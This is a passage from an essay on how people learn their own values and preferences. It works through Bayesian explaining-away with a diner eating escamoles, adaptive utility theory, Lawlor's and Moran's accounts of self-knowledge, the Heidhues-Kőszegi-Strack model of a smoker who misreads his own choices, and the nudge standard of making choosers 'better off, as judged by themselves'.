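The "is-ought gap" in their title is the gap between how things are and how they ought to be. If facts about the world cannot settle what to value, it is puzzling that people seem to learn about their values from experience. Wentworth and Lorell answer that rewards are the relevant experience. However, the diner is inferring one fact from another, because it is a fact about her that she values escamoles. This leaves open whether she ought to value them. Their answer does explain how she could be wrong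 about her own values and find out.

### When a reflex explains the disgust

The diner's final reflection is an example of what statisticians call explaining away. If a pavement is wet, it has probably rained. But if we learn that a sprinkler was on all night, the wet pavement is no longer much evidence of rain.

We can work through the diner's case with illustrative numbers. She starts with even odds, a probability of 0.5 that she values the dish. She thinks that she would feel disgust with a probability of 0.1 if she valued it and 0.8 if she did not. Once she feels disgust, Bayes' rule gives the new probability that she values it:

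(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.11

Now suppose she knows that she has a strong reflex against eating insects. She would then expect disgust with a probability of 0.9 if she valued the dish and 0.95 if she did not:

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.49

Her disgust feels the same in both cases, but in the second it is almost worthless as evidence because she would probably have felt it anyway.

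If she is unsure whether she has the reflex, the result lies in between. Suppose she gives it an even chance and thinks that having it is unrelated to whether she values the dish. The probability of disgust then averages 0.5 if she values the dish and 0.875 if she doesn't, so after feeling disgust, she should put the probability that she values it at 0.36. If she later becomes certain that she has the reflex, she should raise that to 0.49, and if she becomes certain that she doesn't, she should lower it to 0.11.

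Explaining away the disgust only cancels it as evidence, so at 0.49 the diner is about where she began. She needs some other reason to think that she values ant larvae, and the taste could provide one. If enjoying the first mouthful had already raised her probability to 0.75, and we treat the taste and the disgust as separate pieces of evidence, disgust would lower it to 0.27 without the reflex to explain it and to 0.74 with the reflex.

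### Ordering before she knows what she likes

The diner has to order before she has finished learning what she likes. Standard decision theory offers her little help, because it assumes that she already knows her utilities, the numbers that measure how good each outcome is for her. Cyert and DeGroot (1987) point out in *Adaptive Utility* that the theory lets people revise their probabilities in light of new information but makes no provision for revising their utilities. Their alternative allows a person to be uncertain about her utilities too.

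Houlding (2008), in *Sequential Decision Making with Adaptive Utility*, argues that someone who accepts the traditional axioms of utility theory should then choose the option with the highest expected adaptive utility. For an option *d*, this is:

Σ P(θ) × u(*d*, θ)

Each θ is one set of preferences she might have, P(θ) is the probability that she has it, and u(*d*, θ) is how good option *d* would be for her if she had those preferences. She multiplies P(θ) by u(*d*, θ) for every θ and adds up the results.

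Suppose the diner has never tasted escamoles and thinks there is a 0.4 probability that she values them. A plate is worth 10 units to her if she does and nothing if she doesn't. She knows that soup is worth 5. The escamoles have an expected utility of 0.4 × 10 = 4, so if she will eat at the restaurant only once, she should have the soup.

If she is staying for several nights, what she learns from the first plate can improve her later orders. Suppose one plate is enough to tell her whether she likes escamoles. From the second night on, she then orders them with a probability of 0.4 and soup with a probability of 0.6, for an expected value of 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 5 = 7 a night. Compared with ordering soup every night, trying the larvae lowers her expected value by 1 unit on the first night and raises it by 2 on every night after that.

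She may still be unsure whether she values the dish after one plate. Suppose she would enjoy the first plate with a probability of 0.8 if she valued the dish and 0.3 if she did not. Enjoying it would raise her probability of valuing the dish from 0.4 to 0.64, and she would order it again. Not enjoying it would lower the probability to 0.16, and she would go back to soup. Each outcome has a probability of 0.5, so her later dinners are worth 0.5 × 6.4 + 0.5 × 5 = 5.7 a night.

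| Nights | Soup every night | Escamoles first, if one plate settles it | Escamoles first, if one plate is only a hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 10 | 11 | 9.7 |
| 3 | 15 | 18 | 15.4 |
| 10 | 50 | 67 | 55.3 |

Cyert and DeGroot (1987), in *Some Examples of Adaptive Utility*, call this kind of exploration an investment that yields information. Exploration also makes choices harder to interpret. An observer who sees the diner order escamoles on her first night might infer that she ranks them above soup, when she actually expects to like them less. If she then returns to soup, the observer might call her inconsistent, though she has followed one plan throughout.

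The calculation requires utilities on a common scale. Doubling every utility the diner would have if she valued larvae, to 20 for escamoles and 10 for soup, would change none of her preferences in that case. But it would raise the expected utility of escamoles to 8, and that of soup only to 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 5 = 7, so she should now order the larvae even if she is staying for one night. Houlding therefore has to construct utilities that are commensurable, meaning that they can be compared across the different preferences she might have. One way would be to choose two outcomes she is sure about, such as having soup and going hungry, and give each of them the same utility in every case. That works only if she already knows some of her preferences and they do not depend on the ones in doubt, so it would not help someone unsure about everything she values.

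### Did she learn about the dish, or did she change?

When a dish turns out better than a diner expected, one natural view is that she has learned something about the dish. On this view, she has always liked certain tastes and cared about her health, and she knew her utilities for both. She was uncertain only about what escamoles, or ant larvae, would provide, and has now found out that they taste good and are good for her.

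This seems the right account of what happens when she hears that the larvae are healthy, because she applies a value she already has to a new fact. It may also be right about the first mouthful, though a single mouthful can be evidence about both the dish and her own tastes. If she had disliked it, she might have concluded that she does not like larvae or that the cook had ruined them, and she would have had to eat some elsewhere to find out which.

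But the objection does not explain her final reflection. By then, she knows what escamoles are, how they taste and what they do for her health, and she still wonders how much her disgust should count. Wentworth and Lorell also mention people who pursue something for a long time and then decide that they were following a social script. Such people usually know the thing they pursued quite well, but they come to doubt whether they ever valued it.

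Another objection is that the person's values have changed. Suppose someone believed at fifteen that some cause was the highest purpose of human life, and now finds this embarrassing. Wentworth and Lorell present such cases as corrected beliefs, but he may have been right about his values at the time. People say "I used to care about that", which describes a change without implying a mistake.

If he was wrong about himself, his belief was already false at fifteen, whereas if he changed, it was true then and became false later. Evidence from that time can help decide which happened. He probably misjudged himself if the meetings bored him and he went because his friends did, but if he came home elated and gladly gave up his weekends, he probably did care and later stopped.

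The same test applies to escamoles. If the diner would have enjoyed them last year, she was already disposed to like them and has discovered this. If she would have hated them then, she has changed. We may never know which is true, since she didn't try any last year, but this ordinary ignorance about the past doesn't show that learning about one's values is impossible. Most people probably discover some of their values and change others over their lives.

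### The apple on the television

A third objection is that no evidence could settle which rewards are errors. Suppose someone who loves singing falls ill and finds that singing no longer means anything to her. She could say that she still values singing and that the illness is interfering with her rewards. Or she could say that what she values is singing while healthy. Both descriptions fit everything she has felt and will fit whatever she feels next.

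The diner has the same problem. The figures of 0.9 and 0.95 hold only if her reflex is separate from her values. If she counted an aversion to insects among her values, learning how strong it is would be further evidence that she does not value the dish, so her probability that she values it should fall instead of rising to 0.49. The flat-hunter similarly had to decide whether a bad journey home distorted her weights or helped her appreciate what commuting was like.

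Wentworth and Lorell answer with an analogy to a television showing a computer-generated apple. There is no real apple, but a viewer can still learn about the one on the screen. If she sees a spot on it, she can predict that the spot will still be there in a moment. If the left half of the screen goes blue, she will think something is wrong with the television, not that half the apple has become a blue square. If the apple gradually turns into a different one, she can watch it change. In the analogy, rewards are the television and values are the apple. Values exist only as a pattern in the rewards, but a person can still make discoveries about that pattern, notice when something disrupts it and see it change over the years.

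This is a good answer to the worry that there is nothing to learn about unless values exist separately from rewards. It also allows for changes in values. But it fits poorly with Wentworth and Lorell's statement that values are a structure inside the mind, because a structure in the brain would be more like a real apple somewhere behind the screen. It also gives us no way to tell which rewards are errors. The viewer recognises the blue patch as a fault because she has seen real apples and broken televisions. If she were watching an abstract animation, the blue patch might be part of the film. Nobody has seen a person's values apart from her rewards, so nobody has learned in this way what a faulty reward looks like.

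Wentworth and Lorell accept that the evidence may leave some disputes unsettled. They say this is normal for hidden quantities in statistics, such as the temperature of a gas. In a simple model, temperature determines how widely the speeds of the particles vary, but even someone who knew the velocity of every particle would remain slightly uncertain about the temperature. If two people have similar rewards and reach different conclusions about their values, it would be because they had different prior assumptions, which would have some physical basis in each of them.

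The comparison makes the problem look smaller than it is. With 200 velocity measurements along one axis, an estimate of the temperature is typically off by about 10%, and with 20,000 by about 1%. More measurements also bring people with different starting assumptions closer to agreement. But if two descriptions of the singer's values give the same probability to every feeling she could have, her feelings can't change the odds between them, and two people who disagree about which description is right will disagree just as much after a lifetime of evidence.

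The disagreement can concern very important matters, such as whether to enter a machine that gives wonderful experiences of a life that isn't real. Some people would refuse, while others would happily enter as long as they forgot having done so. Someone who feels horror at the machine can treat the horror as evidence that she values contact with reality, or she can explain it away. If her prior assumptions decide which she does, her values are at least not simply whatever she now believes they are, because she could be wrong about those assumptions too. But her interpretation of the horror then rests on an assumption that none of her rewards supports.

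Rewards may also leave out part of what a person values. Aronowitz imagines Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and later became an atheist. Her conscious thoughts, feelings and choices are now secular. Yet when she plans lunch she still asks whether to have meat or dairy, and she still counts days from sunset. Aronowitz argues that Masha continues to value aspects of her former life, because these ways of dividing up meals and days affect what she does. For example, asking "meat or dairy?" can lead to a different meal from asking "spicy or not?".

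If Masha's habit of keeping meat and dairy apart regularly affects what she eats, it belongs in any full description of how she is disposed to choose. This holds even though she does not judge that she should keep them apart, and in that sense has no preference for doing so. She would not discover this habit by asking herself which foods she likes, because it affects which options she considers.

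### Katherine's second child

In *Knowing What One Wants*, the philosopher Krista Lawlor (2009) examines a much more serious decision. Katherine is watching her young son sleep when the words "have another" come into her head. She isn't sure whether they are an answer, a question or something else, but she now wonders whether she wants a second child.

Katherine begins to notice her own reactions. While putting away clothes her son has outgrown, she lingers over the memory of holding a newborn. When an acquaintance says she is pregnant, Katherine feels something that could be envy. She tries out the thought "I think I want another" to see whether she resists it. She may also deliberately replay what she has been imagining to examine it more closely. She might then realise that she always pictures a child exactly like her son, and conclude that what she really wants is to have him all over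 again.

Lawlor calls this causal self-interpretation. Katherine treats her memories, images and feelings as effects and infers the desire that most likely caused them. Her reasoning has the same form as the diner's, though she draws on more than pleasure and disgust. She can also give her daydreams about newborns less weight as evidence that she wants a second child if her longing for her son's infancy is enough to explain them. Katherine already has a child and knows quite well what it is like, so it would be hard to claim that she is only learning about the thing she might want, as one might say of the diner.

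Lawlor offers two signs that Katherine has identified a desire. The desire she attributes to herself explains what has been going on in her mind, and attributing it changes what she thinks and feels next. She stops asking "Do I want this?" and starts asking "How might we?", and she feels new hope or anticipation. Lawlor does not think either sign is conclusive. Some people find uncertainty so uncomfortable that they settle on the first answer they reach and try to live by it.

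The change in Katherine's feelings is also ambiguous because saying "I want another child" may have helped to produce the desire, rather than her having discovered one she already had. Similarly, people in the photograph experiments liked a face more after wrongly believing they had chosen it.

Many philosophers doubt that people normally learn what they want by inference. Lawlor discusses Sydney Shoemaker's view that a rational person who wants something will say yes when asked "Shall I give you this?", and needs no further evidence to know that she wants it. This is plausible for a thirsty person offered a glass of water. But if somebody could offer Katherine a second child, she probably wouldn't know the answer at once. Lawlor thinks Katherine would have to attend to the thoughts and images the question provoked.

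Even small desires can take effort to identify. Eric Marcus, in *Knowing what you Want*, describes being very hungry in a restaurant where everything looks good, and reading the menu more closely to find out what he wants. He considers the dishes rather than introspecting, yet he could still get the answer wrong and regret his order. Marcus is discussing desires connected with the prospect of pleasure, and regret provides some check on whether he identified them correctly. Katherine cannot check her answer so easily, because having the child would also change what she wants.

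### Making up one's mind

The philosopher Richard Moran thinks that a person who asks what she wants usually answers by considering what is worth wanting, just as a person who wonders whether she fears unemployment normally considers whether unemployment is something to fear. When Katherine asks whether she wants a second child, she considers whether having a second child is desirable. She weighs the reasons and makes up her mind, and she knows what she wants because she has just decided it.

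Moran does not claim that people deliberate about every desire, or that deliberation is the only way to know a desire. Someone may accept her therapist's word that she wants revenge. But if she sees no reason for revenge and cannot endorse the desire, she knows about it much as she would know about another person's. Moran holds that ordinary self-knowledge involves the authority to make up one's own mind as well as accurate information.

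On his view, believing that one has a preference can help create it. If Katherine concludes on good grounds that she wants another child, and the conclusion takes hold, it becomes true partly because she reached it. She need not have already had a fully formed preference.

Lawlor objects that this confuses what a person wants with what she should want. Katherine can set aside whether another child would be sensible and ask whether she keeps thinking about it because she wants one or because her family expects it. She can find that she wants one and still decide against it. She can also spend years pursuing something she believes is worth wanting without wanting it. Jonathan Webber (2016) argues that Moran's account can apply to desires only if a person already has some other way of knowing them. This seems right at least when her desires are part of what she has to weigh, since Katherine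 can hardly decide how much her longing for a baby should count before she knows whether she has it.

The two accounts are easier to combine than this dispute suggests, because desires differ in how far they respond to reasons. Moran himself recognises that some, such as hunger, simply come over a person. By contrast, a person's desire to change jobs depends on what she believes about the new job, and will normally disappear if that job turns out to be worse than her old one. Making up her mind can change a desire that responds to her judgement in this way, but she can only find out what her other desires are and decide what to do about them.

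Katherine can try to make up her mind and fail. She may conclude that she should want a second child, tell everyone that she wants one, and then feel only dread when she looks at the old cot. In that case, her announcement was at best premature. The dread is evidence that her conclusion did not produce the desire, and she can learn this only by the kind of inference that Lawlor describes. If making up her mind always succeeded, her beliefs about her preferences could never be false, and we would be close to the circularity problem again.

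Moran's account also changes how we might read the diner's final reflection. Wentworth and Lorell say she discounts her disgust partly because she does not endorse it. They treat this as reasoning about causes, in which the feeling is weak evidence about her values because a reflex produced it. But she can know that a reflex caused her disgust without knowing whether the reflex is one of the things she values or interferes with them. If she excludes the reflex because she does not endorse it, she has decided what to count as her own, and the figures of 0.9 and 0.95 already reflect that decision.

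## The agent who misreads its own past choices

A smoker may believe that he cares a great deal about his future health, yet keep smoking more than he planned to. To explain this, he might conclude that he cares less about the future than he thought. Or he might continue to believe he is prudent and reason that he would have cut down if smoking were really dangerous, so it probably does him little harm. He then has less reason to hold back, and smokes more.

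*Misinterpreting Yourself* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack, 2025) models people who protect their view of themselves in this way. Their false view of themselves leads them to false beliefs about other things, which change what they do.

### A smoker who forgets his reasons

The model divides time into periods, which we can take to be days. It uses these symbols:

- Θ is a fixed fact that the smoker does not know, such as how much he gets out of a cigarette on a typical day.
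- s_t is the signal he observes on day *t*. It equals Θ + ε_t, where ε_t is a random disturbance that averages zero. On a stressful day, for example, a cigarette may appeal to him more than usual.
- a_t is his action on day *t*, here the number of cigarettes he smokes.
- v(a_t, s_t, Θ) is the objective he acts on.
- ṽ(a_t, s_t, Θ) is the objective he believes he acts on. He also wishes that he acted on it, because he thinks it less flawed.

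If we take preferences to be dispositions to choose, v represents his actual preferences and ṽ his believed preferences.

Each day he observes the signal and chooses the action with the highest expected v. Afterwards he remembers how much he smoked, but not the signal or how good the day turned out. He works out what signal would have made someone with the objective ṽ smoke that much, treats it as the signal he saw, and updates his belief about Θ by Bayes' rule. He never updates his belief that he acts on ṽ.

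The agent goes wrong in the long run only if he both forgets his signals and misjudges his motives. If he remembered his signals, he could learn Θ from them, whatever he believed about his motives. If he knew his motives, he could infer the forgotten signals from his actions.

It may seem odd that he forgets how much he enjoyed smoking, since the diner learned about her values from such feelings. Heidhues and colleagues therefore describe a variant in which he feels an urge of a certain strength but never has access to the reasons for it. Even if he remembers every feeling perfectly, none of them contradicts his self-model as long as some signal would have given a person with the objective ṽ the same urge.

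Assuming that he never revises his view of himself is also extreme, as Heidhues and colleagues acknowledge. But they cite Anastassia Fedyk's *Asymmetric Naivete* (2021), in which the average participant understood other people's tendency to overweight the present almost perfectly but was completely unaware of having the same tendency.

### A belief that his own behaviour confirms

Suppose the smoker settles on a belief θ̃ about Θ and acts on it for a long time. He infers a signal from each day's smoking. If θ̃ explains the inferred signals better than any other value of Θ, he has no reason to change his mind. Heidhues and colleagues call such a belief a self-observation equilibrium.

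Let π_θ(s) be the best action according to v for someone who believes θ and observes s, and let π̃_θ(s) be the best action according to ṽ. When the smoker observes s, he does π_θ̃(s). Looking back, he infers the signal s̃ for which π̃_θ̃(s̃) equals what he did. The belief θ̃ is a self-observation equilibrium if *z* = θ̃ maximizes the average of log *f*(s̃ − *z*), where *f* is the probability density of the disturbances. Because the model assumes that the disturbances are normally distributed, this condition holds exactly when the signals he infers average θ̃.

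In the clearest case, his behaviour matches his expectations completely:

π_θ̃(Θ + ε) = π̃_θ̃(θ̃ + ε) for every ε

The agent is wrong about both Θ and his own objective, but together his false beliefs lead him to expect the actions he actually takes. The two errors cancel in his forecasts, but their effects on his life do not.

### Present bias in numbers

Present bias is a tendency to overweight the present compared with how one would want to choose in advance. The investor who backed out when the day came had it. In the model, the smoker multiplies future harm by β when he chooses, but believes that he multiplies it by a larger number, β̃. His true objective is:

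v = u(a) + φa − βκa, where φ = *l*Θ + (1 − *l*)s

Here u(a) + φa is what he gets out of smoking today, κ is the future harm from each cigarette, and *l* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far today's enjoyment depends on the long-run fact rather than the day's signal. The formula for ṽ is the same, with β̃ in place of β.

Allcott, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Are High-Interest Loans Predatory?*, estimated discount factors of 0.73 for β and 0.92 for β̃ among people with little experience of payday loans, which are small, expensive loans that borrowers often roll over. Suppose our smoker has the same two factors. For illustration, let the other values be Θ = 20, κ = 10 and *l* = 0.5, and let u(a) be −a²/2, so that each further cigarette gives him less. If he believes θ, he smokes 0.5θ + 0.5s − 7.3 cigarettes but thinks his rule is 0.5θ + 0.5s − 9.2.

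He starts with the correct belief that Θ is 20. On an average day, he expects to smoke 10.8 cigarettes and smokes 12.7. Later he remembers smoking 12.7. Someone with a factor of 0.92 would have smoked that many only if 10 + 0.5s − 9.2 = 12.7, so he infers that the signal s was 23.8 and concludes that cigarettes were unusually appealing that day. But he finds the same thing on most days, so he comes to believe that he enjoys smoking more than he had thought.

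| His belief about Θ | Cigarettes he expects to smoke | Cigarettes he smokes | Signal he infers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10.8 | 12.7 | 23.8 |
| 22 | 12.8 | 13.7 | 23.8 |
| 23.8 | 14.6 | 14.6 | 23.8 |

The figures are for average days, and each row treats his belief as certain. While he is still unsure about Θ the steps are slightly different, but they lead to the same place. Heidhues and colleagues prove that his beliefs converge with probability 1 to a single self-observation equilibrium:

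θ̃ = Θ + (β̃ − β)κ / (1 − *l*)

With these numbers, he ends up believing that Θ is 20 + 1.9/0.5 = 23.8. He now predicts his smoking perfectly, but smokes 1.9 cigarettes a day more than he would if he knew himself. The error grows when his choices respond less to the day's signal, because explaining the same surprise then takes a more extreme signal. If *l* were 0.8, he would end up believing that Θ was 29.5 and would smoke 20.3 cigarettes a day.

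The smoker at the start of this section knew his enjoyment but was unsure about the harm. Heidhues and colleagues cover this case in another version of their model. With the same discount factors, *l* at 0.5 and a true harm of 10, he comes to believe that the harm is only 63% of its true size, and smokes 14.2 cigarettes instead of 12.7. In an extension, a person can be unsure about both the enjoyment and the harm, and get both wrong.

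Someone who underestimates the harm is wrong about cigarettes, whereas someone who overestimates his enjoyment is wrong about another of his own preferences. He reached that error by reasoning carefully from his mistake about the first preference.

### Worse by his own standard

The main result concerns problems that Heidhues and colleagues call equi-directional. In these problems, a higher signal and a higher Θ push the best action in the same direction, under both v and ṽ. Choices about how much to smoke or exercise usually fit, because a person who learns that exercise is good for him has reason to do more of it every day. The result also requires the best actions under v and ṽ to differ, whatever the agent observes and believes. Each function must have a single best action that rises or falls steadily with the signal, so that the agent can infer a signal from what he did.

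Under these conditions, for every signal and every self-observation equilibrium:

ṽ(π_θ̃(s), s, Θ) < ṽ(π_Θ(s), s, Θ)

Two people have the same objective v. One thinks his objective is ṽ, while the other knows it is v and has therefore learned the true Θ. The mistaken person does worse according to ṽ, the objective he believes he has and wishes he had. Heidhues and colleagues call his self-view self-defeating.

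Suppose that v makes the smoker smoke more than ṽ would, as in the example. He infers stronger signals than he really saw, so his belief ends up above Θ. This makes him smoke even more, moving him further from the number that is optimal under ṽ. Similarly, if someone exercises less than he expects to, he concludes that exercise is more unpleasant than it is and does even less.

With the utility function in our example, smoking *d* cigarettes more or fewer than the best number lowers utility by d²/2. The table shows how the two smokers do under three objectives. One of these gives future harm its full weight, as a smoker would choose for himself just before each day begins.

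| Weight on future harm | Best number of cigarettes | Loss if he knows himself and smokes 12.7 | Loss if he is mistaken and smokes 14.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.73, his true objective | 12.7 | 0 | 1.8 |
| 0.92, his perceived objective | 10.8 | 1.8 | 7.2 |
| 1, his wish in advance | 10 | 3.6 | 10.6 |

The result can fail when the uncertainty is about when to do something. Suppose a student has a fixed amount of work to finish and must decide how much to do now. She should leave more for later if she is unusually busy now, but do more now if she is busy in general, because later will be no easier. The signal and the fundamental fact therefore have opposite effects on how much she should do now.

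Suppose she also has a true factor of 0.73 and believes it is 0.92. She keeps putting work off and, because she thinks she is patient, infers that she must be very busy. She comes to believe that her time later will be 0.92/0.73 = 1.26 times as valuable as it really will be. When she decides, she multiplies that inflated value by 0.73, which gives 0.92 times the true value, so she works exactly as the patient person she believes she is. The two errors cancel exactly here because she is assumed to be equally likely to be busy in each period, independently of the other. Under other assumptions she can do far too much work early, and Heidhues and colleagues show that the damage can be arbitrarily large.

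### Correcting a belief without an outside standard

With the flat-hunter's self-model as the standard for what counts as better, we could not tell a correction from the effects of a bang on the head. Now suppose the smoker discovers that his factor is 0.73, works out that he enjoys cigarettes less than he thought, and goes from 14.6 a day to 12.7. His loss falls from 7.2 to 1.8 under the objective he used to think he had, and from 1.8 to 0 under the one he now knows he has. Both standards favour the change, which would rarely be true of a change caused by a bang on the head. This gives us a reason to call the smoker's change a correction without using a standard he has never held.

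This makes progress on the circularity problem, but it depends on separating what he values from what he believes about the world. As long as he believes that Θ is 23.8, he will calculate that 14.6 cigarettes is the right number. A critic can take his values from his self-model but has to get the facts elsewhere. A defender of the circular definition could include his belief about Θ in the self-model and insist that 14.6 is therefore better for him. She would then also have to say that he cannot be wrong about how harmful smoking is for him, which few people would accept.

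The student passes only half of the test. If she learned that her factor was 0.73 and corrected her idea of how busy she is, she would start putting off too much work by the standard she used to think was hers. She meets that standard better with her false self-model than she would with a true one. So a false belief about oneself is not always bad by one's own standards, and we still need the facts about her choices to call her belief false, whatever its benefits.

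### Finding out which objective he acts on

We know the smoker's true factor is 0.73 because we stipulated it, but even a well-equipped observer could get a real smoker's factor wrong.

Heidhues and colleagues imagine a researcher who knows how much the smoker smokes, how much he expects to smoke and what he would pay in advance to smoke slightly less. His forecasts are accurate, which economists commonly treat as a sign of self-knowledge, so she concludes that he understands himself. He would pay 0.8 per cigarette avoided, which is what someone with a factor of 0.92 would pay if the full harm were 10. She therefore takes 0.92 to be his true factor as well. But she wrongly assumes that he knows how much he enjoys smoking. Avoiding a cigarette is worth 4.6 to him when future harm is given its full weight. Heidhues and colleagues call his condition "apparent sophistication".

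He mispredicts his own behavior when circumstances change. If the harm per cigarette rises from 10 to 11, he expects to cut down by 0.92 cigarettes but cuts down by only 0.73. To explain the difference, he decides that he must enjoy smoking even more than he thought, and his smoking rises again until it is only 0.54 cigarettes below its original level. With *l* at 0.8, the increase in harm would eventually lead him to smoke 0.03 cigarettes more than before. He would also mispredict his behavior in a new setting. For example, a dieter may learn that he cannot stick to his present diet and still expect to stick to the next one, because he blames the diet.

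The payday borrowers fit this model fairly well. Among experienced borrowers, Allcott and colleagues estimated that the true and perceived factors were both 0.86. If people learned the truth about their impatience, the perceived factor should have fallen towards 0.73. In the model, the measured "true" factor instead rises towards 0.92, which is closer to 0.86 than 0.73 is. Experienced borrowers also overestimated how much they would respond to a payment for borrowing less, which is hard to explain if they had learned how impatient they were.

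But the experienced and inexperienced borrowers may have differed in patience to begin with. Allcott and colleagues also suggest that people understood their impatience all along and learned only how costly repayment would be. Heidhues and colleagues concede that no study has explicitly tested for apparent sophistication. They also point to surveys in which smokers are more likely than ex-smokers to believe that smoking helps them relax or concentrate. These surveys are weaker evidence because people who get less out of smoking may find it easier to quit.

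An experiment on a related error provides more direct evidence. Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack showed in *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning* (2018) that a person who overestimates his ability can draw self-defeating conclusions about everything else that affects his results. Goette and Kozakiewicz tested that theory in *Experimental Evidence on Misguided Learning* (2018) and found that letting overconfident people gather new information by experimenting sometimes made their beliefs worse. This supports the general mechanism, though the participants misjudged their ability, not what they wanted.

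The assumption that people remember their actions correctly is also doubtful. According to Corvinus University, a study by Bakó, Ertl and Kiss found that participants with present bias remembered their past choices as more far-sighted than they had been. If the smoker remembered smoking 10.8 cigarettes on a day when he smoked 12.7, he would have no surprise to explain and would not come to overestimate his enjoyment. He would still be wrong about his motives, but because he misremembered his behaviour rather than misinterpreted it. Heidhues and colleagues say their model applies only to people who remember their actions, or are reminded of them, unselectively.

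### Which objective should he follow?

Once the smoker knows himself, he smokes 12.7 cigarettes a day. He may still wish he smoked 10.8, or 10, and might ask his wife to hide the packet. His true objective is a reason against hiding it, while his perceived objective and his wish in advance are reasons for it. The result shows that 12.7 is better than 14.6 by all three standards, but not which of 12.7, 10.8 and 10 is best.

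Heidhues and colleagues call the lower factor a bias, as most people would for smoking, and they make the same kind of judgement about prejudice. Suppose an employer believes that he treats everyone equally but gives a minority 1 unit less than his estimate of their merits justifies. If the groups are equally deserving and *l* is 0.5, he comes to believe that the minority deserve 2 units less, and gives them 2 units less. Had he known about his prejudice, he would have given them only 1 unit less, even without trying to overcome it. Few people would say that he should act on his prejudice because it is his real objective.

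But the mathematics is the same when the motive the agent disowns is the more admirable one. A landlord might think of himself as a hard-headed businessman, and want to be one, but be soft on tenants who fall behind. If he explains his leniency by supposing that they are poorer than they are, he forgives more rent than he would if he knew he was soft. By his hard-headed standard, he would do better to learn that he is soft, but it doesn't follow that becoming hard-headed would be better.

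## The cafeteria: "better off, as judged by themselves"

One way to choose between 12.7, 10.8 and 10 cigarettes is to ask the smoker which number is best for him. In *Nudge* (2008), the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein propose a standard of this kind for anyone who arranges other people's choices. As the economist Robert Sugden points out, they say their recommendations are designed to "make choosers better off, as judged by themselves". A nudge steers people towards an option but leaves them free to take another. Examples are a reminder, a warning label and a default, the option people get if they do nothing.

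### A line of food with no neutral order

Thaler and Sunstein's best-known example is an imaginary cafeteria whose director discovers that the order of the food affects what people take. In the version in *Choice Architecture*, by Thaler, Sunstein and Balz, children eat more of the foods at either end of the line than of those in the middle, and more of those at eye level. The director has to put the food in some order, so she will influence what people take whatever she does.

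The cafeteria director could try to give customers what they would choose on their own. Sunstein and Thaler (2003), in *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not an Oxymoron*, reject this option because the customers in their example have no firm preferences until she has arranged the food. If someone takes cake when cake comes first and fruit when fruit comes first, she cannot tell which he would choose on his own. Sunstein and Thaler conclude that she cannot avoid some paternalism and should choose the arrangement she thinks would leave customers best off.

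Such a customer need not be indifferent between the desserts, although the simplest version of revealed preference implies that he is, since he has taken each one when he could have had the other. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden describe a customer called Joe who would pay a little extra for whichever dessert is more prominent, which an indifferent person would not do. Joe has a preference on each visit, and it reverses when the director moves the trays.

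### One customer and four judgements

Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, acknowledges that the standard doesn't specify which of a person's judgements counts. It could be the one she makes before the nudge, the one she makes after it, or the one she would make with all the relevant information and no biases.

Suppose an office worker comes to lunch hungry and in a hurry, and takes whichever dessert is in front of her. The director can put cake or fruit salad there, or move both to a side table, in which case the worker goes without. If asked, the worker would rate each dessert by its pleasure minus its harm to her health. She puts the pleasure at 6 for cake and 4 for fruit salad, but doubles both figures when she is hungry. She puts the harm at 8 for cake and 1 for fruit salad, but the fruit salad comes in syrup and actually does 5 units of harm.

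| When we ask her | Cake | Fruit salad | No dessert | Arrangement she favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before lunch, hungry and unaware of the syrup | 12 − 8 = 4 | 8 − 1 = 7 | 0 | Fruit salad in front |
| After lunch | Glad if she had it | Glad if she had it | Glad if she had none | Whichever she got |
| Hungry, but aware of the syrup | 12 − 8 = 4 | 8 − 5 = 3 | 0 | Cake in front |
| Aware of the syrup and no longer hungry | 6 − 8 = −2 | 4 − 5 = −1 | 0 | Both on the side table |

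If we took away her hunger but left her unaware of the syrup, fruit salad would win again, with a score of 3.

The director can't use her judgement after lunch to choose between arrangements, because she will favour whichever one she tries. This is the circularity problem again, except that somebody else now controls the self-model. As in the photograph experiments, people may later approve of a choice partly because they made it. Sunstein recognises this danger and notes that *1984* ends with its hero loving Big Brother.

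Her judgement before lunch depends on a factual mistake about syrup, and few people would object to correcting it. It is harder to say whether her hunger also causes error. Food gives a hungry person more pleasure, and she will eat within minutes, so 12 may be a better forecast for the cake than 6.

Hunger is easier to call a distortion when people choose for another day. Infante and colleagues describe an experiment by Read and van Leeuwen, in which workers chose a free snack to be delivered a week later. Whatever the delivery time, workers were more likely to choose unhealthy snacks, such as Mars bars, if they chose in the late afternoon, when most of them were probably hungrier. Being hungry today is a poor reason for wanting a different snack next week. But we can't conclude from this whether the worker would be better off with the apple or the Mars bar.

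### Subtracting the errors

Thaler and Sunstein say that people often make decisions they would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. Infante and colleagues take what a person would choose under those conditions to be Thaler and Sunstein's real standard for whether that person is better off. To apply it, an economist has to work out what that choice would have been. Infante and colleagues follow Hausman in calling this preference purification, and they use "latent preference" for the ranking it is supposed to recover.

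Suppose the director has watched one regular customer for months. He takes cake at 80% of lunches when cake comes first and at 40% when fruit comes first. A simple model treats position as a nuisance that adds a fixed bonus, *b*, to whichever dessert comes first. Let *d* be the underlying lead of cake over fruit. The formula that Morris and colleagues used for rental homes, with *k* set to 1, then gives:

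cake first: *d* + *b* = ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39

fruit first: *d* − *b* = ln(0.4/0.6) = −0.41

Adding the two lines and halving the result gives *d* = 0.49 and *b* = 0.90. Without the bonus, he would take cake with a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−0.49)) = 0.62. The economist concludes that he has a latent preference for cake.

Economists have built more elaborate models with the same structure. In one by Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer, shoppers give too much weight to whichever feature of a product differs most from the average. An economist who observes enough choices can remove this distortion and recover a fixed set of weights, like the flat-hunter's 0.7 for price.

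Purification is uncontroversial when something outside the customer's mind determines how the options rank. Some energy companies sell the same product at different tariffs, and customers often fail to choose the cheapest when the tariffs are complicated. Infante and colleagues accept that these customers make a mistake, since we can safely assume they would rather pay less for the same electricity.

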